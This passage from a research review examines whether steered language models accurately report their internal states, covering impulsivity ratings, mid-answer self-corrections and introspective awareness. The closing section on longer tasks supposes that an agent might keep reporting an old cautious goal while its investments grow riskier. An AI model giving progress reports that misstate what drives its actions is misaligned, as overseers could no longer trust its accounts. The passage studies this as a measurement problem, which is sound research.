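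Asking for a reason before the choice in the same session is less conclusive. If the gamble is already in the conversation, the model may have computed its likely choice before it starts writing its reason. The stated reason also stays in the conversation and may influence the choice. In the earlier questionnaire study by Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, self-reports about sycophancy predicted behaviour only while they remained in the conversation. It would be better to ask about reasons before showing the gamble, then ask for the choice in a copy of the conversation that leaves out the answer.

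### Ratings of impulsivity

Martorell (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, built directions for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity and asked models to rate their own level of each from 0 to 9. This study is more closely related to risk because the instructions used to build the impulsivity direction mention "willingness to accept risk", along with snap judgements and little planning.

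The March 2026 version mainly tested Llama-3.2-3B in 40 conversations of ten turns. The digits the model wrote barely varied. Its impulsivity rating, for example, was the same in every conversation for the first eight turns. Martorell therefore used the average of the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities, instead.

Steering moved these weighted ratings in the intended direction for all four states. The effect on impulsivity was small, about half a point between doses of −4 and +4, so someone who read only the written digit could easily miss it.

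That version also reported that ratings correlated with the model's state before the question, at 0.51 for impulsivity. The later version, *Don't Ask*, built the probes differently, used 100 conversations per model, corrected for drift over the conversation, and found almost no such link. In the same Llama model, a probe reading one standard deviation higher before the question was associated with an impulsivity rating only 0.02 standard deviations higher. For readings taken after the question, the difference was 0.45 standard deviations.

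As the section on measurement described, asking the model about its state changed that state, and for impulsivity the average shift was towards "impulsive". Asking how impulsive it had felt while writing its last response hardly helped to recover the earlier state. Asking a model afterwards why it took a gamble may also be unreliable, though giving a reason is different from rating a feeling.

Martorell and Bianchi also checked whether steering changed how the models wrote. A judge model read pairs of replies to the same message, one steered in each direction, and picked the one that seemed more impulsive. The table compares the judge's accuracy with the change in the models' ratings from the negative to the positive dose. Random guessing would be right in about 10 of 20 pairs.

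| Model | More impulsive reply correctly identified | Change in impulsivity rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 14 of 20 | +1.2 |
| Llama 3B | 17 of 20 | +1.5 |
| Llama 8B | 18 of 20 | +1.5 |
| Gemma 1B | 15 of 20 | −4.6 |
| Gemma 4B | 19 of 20 | +3.0 |
| Gemma 12B | 18 of 20 | +1.7 |
| Gemma 27B | 10 of 20 | +0.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 16 of 20 | +2.8 |

In most models, the replies sounded more impulsive and the ratings rose. Gemma 1B's replies also tended to sound more impulsive, but its rating fell by nearly half the scale. Across all four states and eight models, the ratings moved as intended in 25 of 32 cases and in the opposite direction in two.

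Comparison with random directions weakens some of these results. In Llama 3B, the impulsivity direction moved the rating by 1.5 points, slightly more than any of 20 random directions. In Llama 1B it moved the rating by 1.3 points, but random directions moved it by up to 2.8. The researchers ran this control only in those two models, so Gemma 1B's large drop may have nothing to do with impulsivity. The judge also rated only how a reply sounded, and a model that sounds impulsive when giving advice may still take the sure $5.

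### Correcting an answer while steered

A model that could notice something pushing it towards a choice might mention this when giving its reasons. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found behaviour that looks like noticing. They asked five models to explain everyday and technical topics while steering them towards unrelated topics. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B, steered towards body positions, began explaining probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation while the steering was still on.

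Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered replies and improved its answer in 3.8%. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion weights, restarted successfully in under 1%. No model restarted in 7,892 trials without steering, so the steering caused the restarts.

But a model can restart without detecting the vector, just from reading the off-topic text. The researchers gave an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B the off-topic openings that steering had produced, as the start of its own reply. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, while the steered model restarted in 2% to 3% in a matched comparison. The unsteered model improved its answer in about 95% of its restarts, against about 50% for the steered one.

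What happens after a restart is harder to explain. McKenzie and colleagues scored how relevant the steered model's text was in three situations, using 447 successful corrections:

- With no earlier text to build on, it scored 8.7.
- After an on-topic passage written without steering, it scored 30.4.
- In the model's own text after a correction, it scored 54.5.

On-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement over the first situation. The rest might come from the wording of the correction, or from an internal process that counteracts the vector. The researchers found 26 internal features linked to self-correction, and switching them off cut restarts by 25%. About half of these features were more active on off-topic text and half were less active, so they don't form a clear detector of off-topic text.

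Steering towards risk would probably cause fewer restarts, because choosing a gamble is a valid answer to the question and doesn't look like a mistake, whereas mentioning body positions in an explanation of probability does. McKenzie and colleagues didn't test risk, and they counted only corrections that the model put into words.

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether models notice changes to their activations. Lindsey added the representation of a known concept to a model's activations and examined what the model reported about its own state. Some models could notice and name the added concept, but only in certain situations. To report accurately on steered risk-taking, a model would also have to recognise that its preference between two options had changed, and in which direction.

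### Goals during longer tasks

A stated goal matters most in tasks with many steps, such as managing a budget for a month. A model might write at the start that it aims to protect the money and then, under steering, move more of it into risky investments. Nobody has measured whether its stated goal would change with its investments, stay the same, or change only when someone asked about it. Sun and Zhang's games, like the card and balloon tasks, required only single decisions.

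Results from single decisions may not carry over to an agent working through a longer task, because the agent's earlier text stays in its context. A cautious plan written before steering could keep later choices cautious, much as on-topic text helped Llama-3.3-70B stay on topic. The agent could also copy its old goal into every progress report while its investments became riskier. Both effects would depend on when steering began, so researchers would need to start it before the first plan in some runs and partway through the task in others.

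Asking the agent for its goal could also disturb the task. Martorell and Bianchi avoided a similar problem by putting each question to a copy of the conversation and discarding the answer, so that later turns never contained it. Researchers could do the same at every step of a budgeting task and compare the goal reported in the copy with the next investment in the original. They could then remove the written plan from some copies. If the agent reported a cautious goal only in copies that included the plan, it would probably be repeating the plan rather than describing what now drives its choices.
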